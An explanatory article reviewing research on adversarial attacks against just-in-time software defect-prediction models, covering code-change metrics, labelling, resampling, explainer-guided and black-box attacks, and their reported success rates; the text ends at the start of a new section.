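# Adversarial attacks on software defect-prediction models and what they show about robustness

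## What is a defect-prediction model, and what does it mean to attack one?

Software defect prediction uses statistical models to estimate where in a program bugs are likely to be, so that reviewers and testers can look there first. Older models rate whole files or packages, often just before a release. Just-in-time (JIT) defect prediction rates each commit, a bundle of edits to a project's repository, as a developer submits it. Many JIT models estimate risk from a short row of numbers, such as how many lines the commit adds and how many people have previously worked on the files it changes, rather than from the code itself. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to that row, or to the commit behind it, that reverses the prediction.

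The standard version comes from Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), whose *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* covered more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They favor predicting defects at the commit level largely because developers forget the details of their changes. A file-level model may flag a file a year after somebody broke it, when the manager has to find out whose change did it and the developer has to reconstruct what the change was for. A warning at check-in goes straight to the author while the reasoning is still fresh. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to direct automated vulnerability testing, still describes the 2013 design as a representative JIT model.

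### From commit to prediction

When a commit arrives, a script computes its code-change metrics from the repository. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) combines the metrics into a risk score between 0 and 1. It labels the commit buggy if the score is above a threshold and clean otherwise. Kamei and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.5.

Teams act on these predictions in different ways. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, imagine a company whose build system holds back every commit predicted buggy and merges the rest automatically. There, a missed bug (a buggy commit predicted clean) enters the product without review, while a false alarm (a clean commit predicted buggy) takes some of a reviewer's time.

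Kamei and colleagues use 14 metrics in five groups.

| Group | Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | ns | Subsystems (top-level directories) modified |
| | nd | Directories modified |
| | nf | Files modified |
| | entropy | How evenly the modified lines spread over the files |
| Size | la | Lines added |
| | ld | Lines deleted |
| | lt | Lines in the files before the change |
| Purpose | fix | Whether the commit fixes an earlier bug |
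| History | ndev | Developers who have changed these files before |
| | age | Average time since the last change to these files |
| | nuc | Distinct earlier commits that last changed these files |
| Experience | exp | Commits the author has made so far |
| | rexp | The same, with recent commits counting for more |
| | sexp | The author's earlier commits to the same subsystems |

If a commit changes 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, the shares p are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is about 1.46. Dividing by log₂ 3, the maximum for three files, gives about 0.92, which is close to an even spread. For rexp, an author with three commits this year, four last year and three the year before gets 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

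Each metric is included because earlier research linked it, or something close to it, to defects. Large or scattered changes cause defects more often, bug fixes tend to introduce new bugs, files that many people have touched contain more defects, and experienced developers introduce fewer. The metrics don't describe what the code does, so two commits with the same values get the same score, even if one adds a division by zero and the other only tidies comments. Half the metrics (lt, ndev, age, nuc and the three experience metrics) describe the history of the files and their author before the commit.

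The metrics also overlap. Kamei and colleagues dropped nd and rexp because they were highly correlated with nf and exp, respectively. They also divided la and ld by lt. Awal and colleagues kept six metrics for a dataset of about 30,000 commits to mobile apps: nd, nf, la, ld, ndev and nuc.

### Labels, and why buggy commits are scarce

A classifier learns from past commits labelled buggy or clean. Developers don't record these labels when they commit, so researchers recover them afterwards with SZZ, an algorithm named after its inventors' initials. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) start from the fix and work backwards. They first look for commits whose messages contain a bug number or a word such as "fixed". They then check the project's bug database to see whether the bug exists and has been resolved. Finally, they use the version-control system's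 "annotate" command to find which earlier commit last modified each line that the fix changed or removed. Those earlier commits are the candidates for the label "buggy".

In their worked example, the fix for bug 42233 changes lines 20, 40 and 60 of a file. The annotate command traces them to commits made on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. The bug was reported on 3 April, so the May and June commits cannot have caused the reported failure. That leaves the February commit, which contains the line "return i/0".

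The procedure is automatic and takes little effort, but it mislabels some commits because the last person to change a line did not necessarily introduce the defect. For two projects, Columba and PostgreSQL, Kamei and colleagues had to use a rougher version that identifies fixes by keyword alone, because the commit messages cite no bug numbers. Awal and colleagues later used the PostgreSQL data, among other datasets, in their attacks.

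Most commits are never identified as the cause of a bug. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (Fu and Menzies, 2017) reports that the share of buggy commits in six open-source projects ranges from 5% in Mozilla to 36% in Bugzilla. Training on such imbalanced data can produce a useless model. A model that predicted "clean" for every Mozilla commit would be right 95% of the time but would catch no buggy commits.

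Researchers therefore even out the training data. Kamei and colleagues deleted clean commits at random until both classes were the same size. Awal and colleagues went the other way and added buggy ones, using the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, or SMOTE. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, had proposed to create new examples of the rare class instead of copying old ones, because copies lead a decision tree to draw ever tighter boxes around the same few points. The rule is

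x_new = x_i + λ (x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1,

where x_i is a buggy commit and x_j is one of its nearest buggy neighbours, usually out of five. Suppose one commit adds 20 lines in 2 files and its neighbour adds 60 lines in 4 files. With λ = 1/4 the synthetic commit adds 30 lines in 2.5 files. No repository contains a commit like that, so a model trained this way has already learned from rows that could not be real.

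Awal and colleagues correctly applied SMOTE only to the training data. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. Their review also finds, from independent studies, that resampling helps less when researchers use a strong learner and tune the threshold, and that it damages calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If half the training rows are buggy but the true share is 5%, risk scores will tend to be too high, and a score of 33% does not mean that a third of such commits are buggy.

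### Models and measures

Awal and colleagues attacked seven classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each metric by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the commit, such as whether it touches more than three files. Bagging trains many copies of a model on random samples of the data and combines their votes. A random forest does this with decision trees and also chooses each test from a random selection of the metrics. Boosting trains models one after another, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and the study includes two versions, AdaBoost and gradient boosting. The seventh classifier is a small neural network, which has a few layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them.

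A code language model is a much larger neural network, pretrained on source code, that takes the text of the change as input instead of a row of metrics. Metric-based models remained in use after deep learning arrived, and *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) cites studies in which these models did better than the deep networks of the time.

The simplest measure of these models is accuracy, the share of all commits that a model classifies correctly. Because of the Mozilla problem, researchers also use precision, the share of flagged commits that are buggy, and recall, the share of buggy commits that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. Kamei and colleagues convert precision and recall into daily numbers of commits. Their open-source projects receive an average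 of 9.4 commits a day, of which 1.9 are buggy. With a precision of 37% and a recall of 67%, the model flags 3.4 commits a day, of which 1.3 are buggy. Developers therefore check 2.1 clean commits a day, and the model misses about 0.6 buggy ones. F1 for these averages is about 0.48.

These measures all depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of buggy commits caught against the share of clean commits wrongly flagged as the threshold moves across its range. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen buggy commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The measures can differ a good deal for the same model. On data from several Java projects, the random forest of Awal and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.88 and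 an AUC of 0.85, but an F1 of only 0.55.

### What counts as an attack

Let x be a commit's row of metrics and f(x) the model's prediction. An adversarial example is a second row x + δ, with δ small, for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). A model is robust if, for most inputs, no δ below some agreed size ε changes the prediction. The classifier divides the space of all possible rows into a clean region and a buggy region, separated by the decision boundary. An attack makes a small change to a row that moves it across this boundary.

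An invented commit shows the mechanics. Take a logistic regression with three metrics and made-up weights:

z = −3 + 0.01 la + 0.2 nf + 0.3 ndev, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The commit adds 40 lines in 3 files that 4 developers have worked on. That gives z = −0.8 and a score of 31%, so the model predicts that the commit is clean. Raising ndev from 4 to 7 changes z to 0.1 and the score to 52%, so the prediction becomes buggy, although the code has not changed. Raising ndev to 6 would give a score of only 45%, and the prediction would stay clean. The model's decision boundary is at z = 0. Adding 81 lines would also cross it, as would adding 20 lines, one file and two developers together.

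Awal and colleagues report a similar real case. A commit in the mobile-app data modifies one directory and four files, adds 25 lines and deletes none. Their logistic regression scores it at 33%. After they alter two metrics, nd (directories modified) and ld (lines deleted), the score rises to 54%.

Attacks differ in how much access they need. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, typically the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each input to change the output fastest. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attack neural networks this way, taking small steps along the gradient until the class changes. This does not work on a decision tree, because its output stays flat and then jumps. A black-box attack only submits inputs and reads the outputs, so it works on any model the attacker can query. Awal and colleagues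 use a black-box attack.

Attacks also differ in what they edit. A feature-space attack edits the metrics before they reach the model and leaves the commit unchanged, as in the invented example. A code-level attack edits the commit, for instance by renaming a variable or adding code that never runs, and the pipeline then recomputes the model's inputs. Only a code-level attack guarantees that some real commit has the altered inputs. Awal and colleagues attack in feature space.

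The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Let X be the set of test commits that the model classified correctly, and x′ the altered version of x. Then

ASR = (number of x in X with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / (number of x in X).

If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 commits and the attack reverses 400 of those predictions, the ASR is 50%. The 200 commits the model originally got wrong do not count. Awal and colleagues report rates of up to 86.6% across six datasets, three of which concern defect prediction. The ASR measures only how often the attack changes a correct prediction. It does not measure how far the attack moved the metrics, or whether the new prediction would be wrong for a commit that really had the altered values.

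### What "small" means in a table

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where it is clear what counts as a small change. An attacker changes thousands of pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and anyone can confirm that the picture still shows the same thing. Researchers usually keep the change small by capping its overall size.

Ballet and colleagues give two reasons why this does not carry over to tables. Columns are not interchangeable the way pixels are, since a change of three means something different for the number of developers than for lines of code. And while most people can tell what a picture shows and whether it looks tampered with, judging a row of numbers takes an expert, who will check some columns more closely than others. Their attack, designed for finance, hides changes in the columns the expert is less likely to check. For example, a lender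 will probably check a loan applicant's income more closely than their number of pets. The attack minimises the total change, weighted by each feature's importance to the expert, and keeps every value within the range found in the data. It succeeded about 95% of the time on three of four credit datasets and 86% of the time on the fourth. Its unweighted changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but they fell on less important columns. The experiments used correlation coefficients in place of an expert's judgement of importance, so they did not test whether the changes would fool a loan officer.

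Awal and colleagues decline to follow this route, on the ground that it is specific to its domain. In software data any edit is in plain view: a 4 has become a 7. They take their criterion from Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, and try to alter as few features as possible. The measure is written ℓ0, and it counts the positions in which the two rows differ:

‖x − x′‖₀ = number of features i with x_i ≠ x′_i.

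For the invented commit, raising ndev from 4 to 7 has an ℓ0 of 1. The combined route, which adds 20 lines, one file and two developers, has an ℓ0 of 3. Adding 20,000 lines, a thousand files and fifty developers would also have an ℓ0 of 3, because ℓ0 counts the metrics that change and ignores how far they move. It also omits a condition that Mathov and colleagues require, that an altered row still obey the validity rules of its domain. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), which reports the average number of altered features as "sparsity", recommends comparing it only within one dataset. Two altered metrics are a third of the row in the mobile-app data but less than a tenth in the Java data, which has 27 metrics.

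Keeping the count low requires knowing which metrics most affect a prediction. Attackers can find these with explainers, tools that researchers built to help developers understand a model's output. An attack guided by explainers changes the most influential metrics, whereas the loan attack avoids changing the features that matter most to a human checker. Awal and colleagues use three explainers, none of which needs access to the model's internals.

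SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the metrics as the players and credits each with its average effect on the score when added to every possible combination of the other metrics.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates many slightly altered copies of one commit and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the copies and their scores. The linear model's weights indicate which metrics matter for commits similar to the original.

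PyExplainer adapts LIME's approach to JIT defect prediction. It lists the metrics behind a prediction, typically one to three in these datasets, with a threshold for each and the direction of change that would raise or lower the risk.

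## How does an attack on code-change metrics work?

With SHAP or LIME as the explainer, the explanation-guided attack of Awal and colleagues has six steps.

1. Train a classifier on 90% of the commits and keep the other 10% for testing.
2. Collect the test commits that the model classifies correctly, since only these count towards the attack success rate (ASR).
3. Run the explainer and rank the metrics by their influence on the predictions.
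4. Raise or lower each of the top k metrics by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a metric's values spread in the training data.
5. Discard any change that would make a metric negative.
6. Give the altered row to the model and see whether the label changes.

With PyExplainer, the attack starts from the explainer's threshold for each metric instead of the commit's own value. Suppose 4 developers have worked on a commit's files, the standard deviation is 10, and PyExplainer links more than 6 developers to higher risk. The SHAP version raises the developer count to 14 (4 + 10), while the PyExplainer version raises it to 16 (6 + 10).

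The rule against negative values removes impossible rows. In the mobile-app data, the standard deviation for directories is 14, so subtracting it from a commit that touches one directory would give −13. The rule also blocks most decreases when a commit is small. In the worked example below, every metric is smaller than its standard deviation, so the attack can only raise them. The attack could change the prediction for such a commit from buggy to clean only if raising some metric makes the model more likely to predict clean.

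The attack is black-box, but it needs the training data to compute the standard deviations, and Awal and colleagues assume the attacker also has the test data. The attacker, whom they imagine as a malicious developer or an outsider, must also intercept the row of metrics before it reaches the model.

### How many metrics to change

SHAP and LIME rank all the metrics, so the attacker has to decide how many to change. Awal and colleagues use what they call the Reverse Elbow Method, named after the elbow method in clustering, where an analyst stops adding clusters once another one brings little improvement. They change the top metric in every correctly classified test commit and record the ASR, then do the same with the top two, and so on up to half of the metrics. If the second metric lowers the ASR, they set k, the number of metrics to change, to 1. Otherwise they stop when a metric adds less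 to the ASR than the one before it.

For a decision tree trained on the mobile-app data, they report these figures:

| Metrics changed | ASR | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ndev | 49.9% | |
| ndev, nd | 58.4% | 8.5 points |
| ndev, nd, nf | 62.4% | 4.0 points |

Changing a second metric adds 8.5 points to the attack's success rate, but changing a third adds only 4.0, so k, the number of metrics changed, is 2. Leaving the third metric unchanged lowers the success rate by 4 points but keeps the change to the input smaller.

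Awal and colleagues also write the trade-off as a formula. They minimise

‖x − x′‖₀ − λ · ASR,

where λ sets how much success is worth one extra changed metric. With the ASR in percentage points, the second metric is worth changing if 8.5λ is greater than 1, and the third if 4.0λ is greater than 1. Choosing k = 2 therefore amounts to choosing a λ between about 0.12 and 0.25. Someone who cared more about success would change three metrics, and someone who cared more about restraint would change one.

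The stopping rule partly determines how few metrics the attack appears to need. The rule doesn't count the first 49.9 points as a gain. If it did, the second metric's 8.5 points would fall short and k would be 1. The rule also gives k = 2 whenever the second metric helps and the third helps less, as usually happens when returns diminish.

Awal and colleagues also use the same value of k for every commit, and they choose it by measuring success on the same test commits for which they report the ASR. An attacker with a single commit would not need a fixed k. They could change one metric, query the model, and change a second only if the label stayed the same. Against this decision tree, changing one metric would be enough about half the time.

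### Why the prediction changes

The mobile-app commit whose risk score rose from 33% to 54% started with these values:

| nd | nf | la | ld | ndev | nuc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

PyExplainer chose the two metrics that the attack raised, nd and ld. Their effect is easier to see in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logistic regression's weighted sum z:

before: ln(0.33 / 0.67) ≈ −0.71

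after: ln(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 0.16

The other four metrics stay the same, so their contributions cancel out, and the whole movement comes from the two altered ones:

w_nd Δnd + w_ld Δld ≈ 0.87,

where w is a metric's weight and Δ is the amount by which it changes. The commit needed 0.71 to cross the boundary at zero. A single metric would have been enough if its own weight times its own change exceeded 0.71. If the two contributed equally, each added about 0.43, and changing only one would have left the score at about 43%, still clean. If nd contributed 0.75 and ld only 0.12, the change to ld was unnecessary. The attack changes every metric that PyExplainer names, so it does not check.

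Awal and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.75 as the minimum for reliable explanations, and this logistic regression falls just short at 0.73. The attack moved the model's score by 0.21 in this example, less than its average for this model of about 0.47 with PyExplainer and 0.61 with SHAP or LIME.

With SHAP or LIME, the attack always changes a metric by one standard deviation, σ, so in logistic regression, raising metric i adds the same amount, w_iσ_i, to the log-odds of every commit. If that amount is 2, the attack reverses all clean predictions with scores above 12% and no others. The ASR of a one-metric attack on logistic regression therefore depends on how many commits have scores within a fixed distance of the boundary. A model whose scores cluster near 50% will look less robust than one with more extreme scores, even if both rank the commits in the same order.

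A decision tree compares metrics with thresholds instead of adding up weights, so changing a metric can affect the prediction only if it crosses a threshold. Suppose a tree first tests ndev, the number of developers, and labels commits clean if it is 6 or less and buggy otherwise. Raising ndev from 4 to 6 does nothing. Raising it to 7 changes the prediction to buggy, and a larger increase has the same effect. Crossing one threshold is enough if the new branch leads to a leaf with the opposite label. Changing a metric that the tree doesn't test on the commit's path has no effect.

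A large fixed step suits a tree like this because going from 4 to 14 developers crosses every split in between, but it can also overshoot. If the tree labels commits with 7 to 12 developers buggy and those with more than 12 clean, a jump to 14 skips the buggy range and the attack fails, although a jump to 7 would have worked.

In a random forest, changing one tree's vote may not be enough. If each of 50 trees has one vote and 30 of them vote clean, the attack has to switch at least six of those votes to defective. Changing one metric can do this if many of the trees test that metric on the commit's path and the change crosses enough of their splits.

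### Attacks that do not use an explainer

Awal and colleagues compare their attack with four others. According to the original papers, only PermuteAttack was designed for tabular data, although they describe all four that way. The other three come from image recognition.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from the model's scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, minimise the distance from the original image plus a penalty that remains positive until the class changes. They cannot read the gradient from a black-box model, so they nudge one input up and then down and compare the results:

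g_i ≈ [f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i)] / 2h,

where f is the function to minimise, e_i changes only input i, and h is 0.0001. An image with 268,203 pixel values would need 536,406 queries for one full gradient. ZOO therefore picks inputs at random and updates one, or a small batch, at a time. For six metrics, a full gradient takes only 12 queries.

The method works very well on logistic regression. In the earlier invented model, z = −3 + 0.01 la + 0.2 nf + 0.3 ndev, and the commit with 40 added lines, 3 files and 4 developers has a z of −0.8. The penalty is the log of the clean score minus the log of the buggy score, which equals −z. Two queries on ndev give a slope of −0.3, which is the model's weight with the sign reversed. Six queries recover all three weights, so an attacker who can see the scores soon knows as much as one who can see inside the model.

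Decision trees are harder for ZOO to attack because a change of 0.0001 rarely crosses a split, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Awal and colleagues found that ZOO reversed none of the decision tree's predictions on the Java data, but most of them on the PostgreSQL data.

The Boundary Attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts with a random image that already gets a different label from the original and moves it towards the original. Each round has a sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small move towards the original. The attack rejects any move that brings back the original label. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the new label, it makes them smaller. It stops when the moves towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

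Awal and colleagues call this method computationally efficient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, say that it needs too many queries to be practical, partly because it learns nothing from rejected moves. Their own attack also needs only labels, but it uses the failures too. Each round has three stages:

- From a point on the boundary, the attack tries many small random moves. It scores a move +1 if it gives the new label and −1 if it gives the original one. The average of the moves, each multiplied by its score, points roughly straight across the boundary.
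- The attack takes a step in that direction, trying a series of step lengths.
- A binary search along the line back to the original finds the boundary again.

The binary search can be shown with one metric, the number of developers. In the invented model, a commit with 4 developers is clean and the same commit with 20 is buggy. The search tries 12 (buggy), 8 (buggy), 6 (clean) and 7 (buggy), which places the boundary between 6 and 7. It would then try fractions and converge on 6.67 developers, because it treats every input as continuous.

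Awal and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as an attack that hops with small changes, skips steps that make little progress, and jumps with larger changes if necessary. The original algorithm has no such stages, and its name refers to an old game and to the short distance that a hop, skip and jump covers. Awal and colleagues ran their experiments with public implementations, so this error should not affect their results.

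PermuteAttack comes from credit scoring. Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, wanted to explain decisions by showing applicants what would have changed them, such as a higher income or a longer credit history. They use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. Applied to a commit, it starts with altered copies of the row, in which some metrics take values from other rows in the training data. It then rates each copy:

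fitness = change in score − ρ₀ × (number of metrics changed) − ρ₁ × (distance moved).

Fitter copies are more likely to become parents. Each child takes a random mix of two parents' metrics. The algorithm then replaces some of the child's metrics with new values from the training data, favouring metrics that have already shifted the score. It always keeps the best copy for the next generation. If the search fails, the algorithm lowers ρ₀ and ρ₁, which allows larger changes.

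With ρ₀ set to 0.05 and distance ignored, increasing the invented commit's ndev from 4 to 7 raises its score from 31% to 52%, for a fitness of 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. Adding 20 lines, one file and two developers instead raises the score to 55%, but the fitness for these three changes is only 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, so the search ranks the single change higher.

PermuteAttack identifies the metrics that matter without a separate explainer. It differs from the explanation-guided attack mainly by trying many values for each metric, so it can find a narrow buggy range that one large step would miss. Every value it uses has occurred in some real row, although the combination may not have. In the comparison, it usually succeeded more often than the explanation-guided attack but changed more metrics. Awal and colleagues also found that repeated runs on the same instance gave different results, because the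 attack makes random choices.

| Attack | Information used | Search method | What it tries to keep small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-guided | Model outputs and training data | One fixed step in the top metrics | Number of metrics changed |
| ZOO | Scores | Estimated gradient | Straight-line distance |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Random walk along the boundary | Straight-line distance |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Estimated direction, then binary search | Straight-line distance or largest single change |
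| PermuteAttack | Scores and training data | Genetic search | Number of metrics changed and straight-line distance |

Awal and colleagues judge all five attacks by the number of metrics changed, which puts the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump at a disadvantage. Both move in random directions that shift every metric a little, and neither tries to limit how many it changes. They changed every metric in every dataset, including all 27 in the Java data. The count ignores distance, so they may still have moved the commits less far than the explanation-guided attack did.

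### Why explanations help an attacker

An attacker looks for what Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "Why not?". For a commit predicted clean, this is a set of metrics whose change can make the prediction buggy. An abductive explanation answers the question "Why?" and is a set of metrics that guarantees the clean prediction as long as they keep their values.

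Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, give the formal definitions. Let v be the commit's row, κ(v) = c the model's prediction, and 𝔽 the set of all permitted rows. A set of metrics Y is a contrastive explanation if

there is a row x in 𝔽 with x_i = v_i for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c,

and no smaller set inside Y has the same property. A set X is an abductive explanation if

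for every row x in 𝔽, x_i = v_i for every i in X implies κ(x) = c,

and again no smaller set inside X will do.

The invented commit illustrates both kinds of explanation. Suppose a commit may add at most 100 lines, touch at most 5 files and involve at most 10 developers. The commit starts at z = −0.8. Raising la from 40 to 100 adds 0.6, raising nf from 3 to 5 adds 0.4, and raising ndev from 4 to 10 adds 1.8. The contrastive explanations are {ndev}, because raising ndev alone can move the commit across the boundary, and {la, nf}, because raising la and nf can do so only together. The abductive explanations are {ndev, la} and {ndev, nf}, because holding either pair fixed keeps the commit classified as clean however the remaining metric changes within these limits.

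To guarantee a prediction, each abductive explanation must include at least one metric from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the prediction could still change. This lets Yu and colleagues compute either list of explanations from the other.

The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the lowest ℓ0, or number of changed metrics, that any attack on the commit can achieve. Here it is 1, because changing ndev alone flips the prediction. Which metrics are enough on their own depends on the values permitted. If a commit could add 200 lines, changing la alone would also flip the prediction.

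If the altered row is a permitted one, a successful attack on k metrics proves that those metrics include a contrastive explanation. A failed attack proves much less, because other values might have worked. Under the same condition, the attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the share of correct predictions that could be reversed by changing k metrics or fewer.

SHAP and LIME estimate how much each metric contributes to the current score; they do not search for contrastive explanations. For logistic regression, if SHAP treats the metrics as independent, it gives each metric a credit of w_i(x_i − mean_i) on the log-odds scale. The attacker wants to know w_iσ_i, the effect of changing the metric by one standard deviation. The two tend to agree when averaged over many commits, because a metric with widely spread values is often far from its mean. They can differ a lot for a single commit.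 For example, SHAP gives no credit to a metric at its mean, even if that metric has a large weight and would be the best one to change.

The rankings do help, though not in every case. Awal and colleagues applied the same step to the lowest-ranked metrics, and then to metrics chosen at random from outside the top k. For a neural network that detects duplicated code, changing the metrics that SHAP ranked highest reversed up to 61% of correct predictions, compared with 11% for the lowest-ranked metrics and 24% for the random ones. But for a decision tree on the same data, changing the metrics that PyExplainer named worked no better than changing the lowest-ranked ones.

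Yu and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME against an exact standard, formal feature attribution, which they define as the share of a prediction's abductive explanations that include a given metric. In the invented example, ndev scores 1, and la and nf both score ½. They computed exact values for logistic regression models on 500 commits from each of two standard defect-prediction datasets, OpenStack (cloud software) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). This took less than a second per commit, because in a logistic regression, raising a given metric always moves the score in the same direction.

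They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Explainer | OpenStack | Qt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.00 | −0.13 |

On average, neither explainer's ranking was meaningfully related to the exact ranking. The attributions differed by 0.33 to 0.39 per metric on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that LIME and SHAP are unreliable. Marques-Silva complains more broadly that explainers of this type offer no guarantees, and cites an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. But the comparison depends, as Yu and colleagues state, on formal feature attribution being the right measure of importance. Their measure counts how often a metric appears in explanations, not how far it can move the score. It also covers every combination of values,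 including ones that never occur in practice. SHAP could do badly by this standard and still be a good guide for an attacker who takes large steps.

This also complicates a suggestion by Awal and colleagues that an attack's success could be used to judge the explainer behind it. By that test SHAP ranks first, LIME second and PyExplainer last, even though PyExplainer was built for defect prediction, specifically to improve on LIME. Pornprasit, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues argue in *PyExplainer* that LIME's random copies often don't look much like the commit being explained, and that LIME divides each metric into ranges too coarse for skewed data. PyExplainer instead finds similar commits in the training data and blends them, partly with the interpolation SMOTE uses. It uses the model to label the blends, then fits a set of rules to the labelled blends. It reports the most important rule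 that the commit satisfies, such as "more than 100 changed lines and fewer than two reviewers".

On OpenStack and Qt, the simple models that PyExplainer fits around each commit were 18% to 38% more accurate than LIME's, measured by AUC. Its poor results in guiding attacks may therefore have more to do with the attack than with the explanations. Awal and colleagues choose k for SHAP and LIME by checking which value works well on the test commits, whereas PyExplainer sets the number of metrics automatically. The step size also differs.

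An attacker who knows the model's weights would not need an explainer. For logistic regression, they could calculate the most each metric can add to the log-odds within its permitted range, then change the metrics one by one, starting with the largest contribution, until the total crosses the decision boundary. This always finds the smallest possible number of changes. Finding that minimum is much harder for forests and neural networks, because it requires a complete logical description of the model and a solver that can handle it.

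## How often do the attacks succeed, and against which models?

Awal and colleagues tested the explanation-guided attack on all 63 combinations of three defect-prediction datasets, seven classifiers and three explainers. They used only 10% of the data for testing because PyExplainer can take a long time to explain a single row. They also attacked models that detect duplicated code and models that identify useful code-review comments, but the highest success rate was against a defect-prediction model.

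Before any attack, the seven models scored as follows:

| Dataset | Rows | Metrics used | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | 30,000 | 6 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.49–0.60 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Java projects | 25,000 | 27 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.37–0.55 | 0.76–0.85 |
| PostgreSQL | 20,431 | 12 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.73–0.82 |

Awal and colleagues call these scores acceptable. The AUC values support that, but the F1 scores are weak, with the lowest, 0.37, for logistic regression on the Java data. The published scores imply that only about 12% to 15% of the Java test rows are buggy, so a model that labelled every row clean would be at least 85% accurate. Of the seven trained models, only the random forest reaches that accuracy, at 88%.

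### The explanation-guided attack

Across the three explainers, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 23.3% to 76.4% on the mobile-app data, from 14.8% to 53.6% on the Java data and from 11.5% to 86.6% on the PostgreSQL data. SHAP produced the highest rate on each dataset. Its results for each model were:

| Model | Mobile apps | Java | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 51.5% | 86.6% |
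| Decision tree | 58.4% | 53.5% | 80.3% |
| Random forest | 60.8% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| Neural network | 70.7% | 53.5% | 67.2% |
| AdaBoost | 72.2% | 53.6% | 77.3% |
| Bagging | 76.4% | 38.3% | 66.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 71.4% | 45.4% | about 57% |

The maximum, 86.6%, came from changing a single metric in each PostgreSQL commit. The logistic regression had been right on 75% of commits, so its accuracy under attack is

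0.75 × (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.10.

The attack turns up to 86.6% of a model's correct predictions into wrong ones, which Awal and colleagues describe as compromising accuracy by up to that percentage. Accuracy itself falls by 65 percentage points, from 75% to 10%, if the attacker leaves the model's existing mistakes alone. By the same calculation, the random forest's accuracy on the Java data falls from 88% to 62%.

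Models that predicted defects better were not consistently harder to attack. On the Java data, the random forest had the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success rate, but on the mobile-app data, bagging had both the highest AUC (0.85) and the highest attack success rate.

The attack usually changed one to three metrics, as the paper's abstract says. An exception was logistic regression on the Java data, where the SHAP version changed six metrics to reach a 51.5% success rate. For the same model and data, the LIME version changed two metrics and reached 32.9%.

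Averaged over the seven models, the explainers compare as follows:

| Explainer | Mobile apps | Java | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69% | 46% | 72% |
| LIME | 57% | 35% | 72% |
| PyExplainer | 36% | 24% | 25% |

SHAP's lead over LIME is less certain than the gap between LIME and PyExplainer. On PostgreSQL, LIME did better than SHAP against four of the seven models. On the mobile-app data, SHAP changed three metrics and LIME only two for three of the models, so part of SHAP's lead there may come from making more changes. Where both changed the same number of metrics, their success rates were almost equal for logistic regression and the decision tree, but SHAP's was still much higher for AdaBoost and bagging.

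Small differences in these tables mean little. Each PostgreSQL or Java rate is calculated from roughly 1,500 to 2,200 correctly classified rows, so the choice of test rows alone could change it by two or three percentage points. Retraining the models could change it further.

### The same attacks on balanced test data

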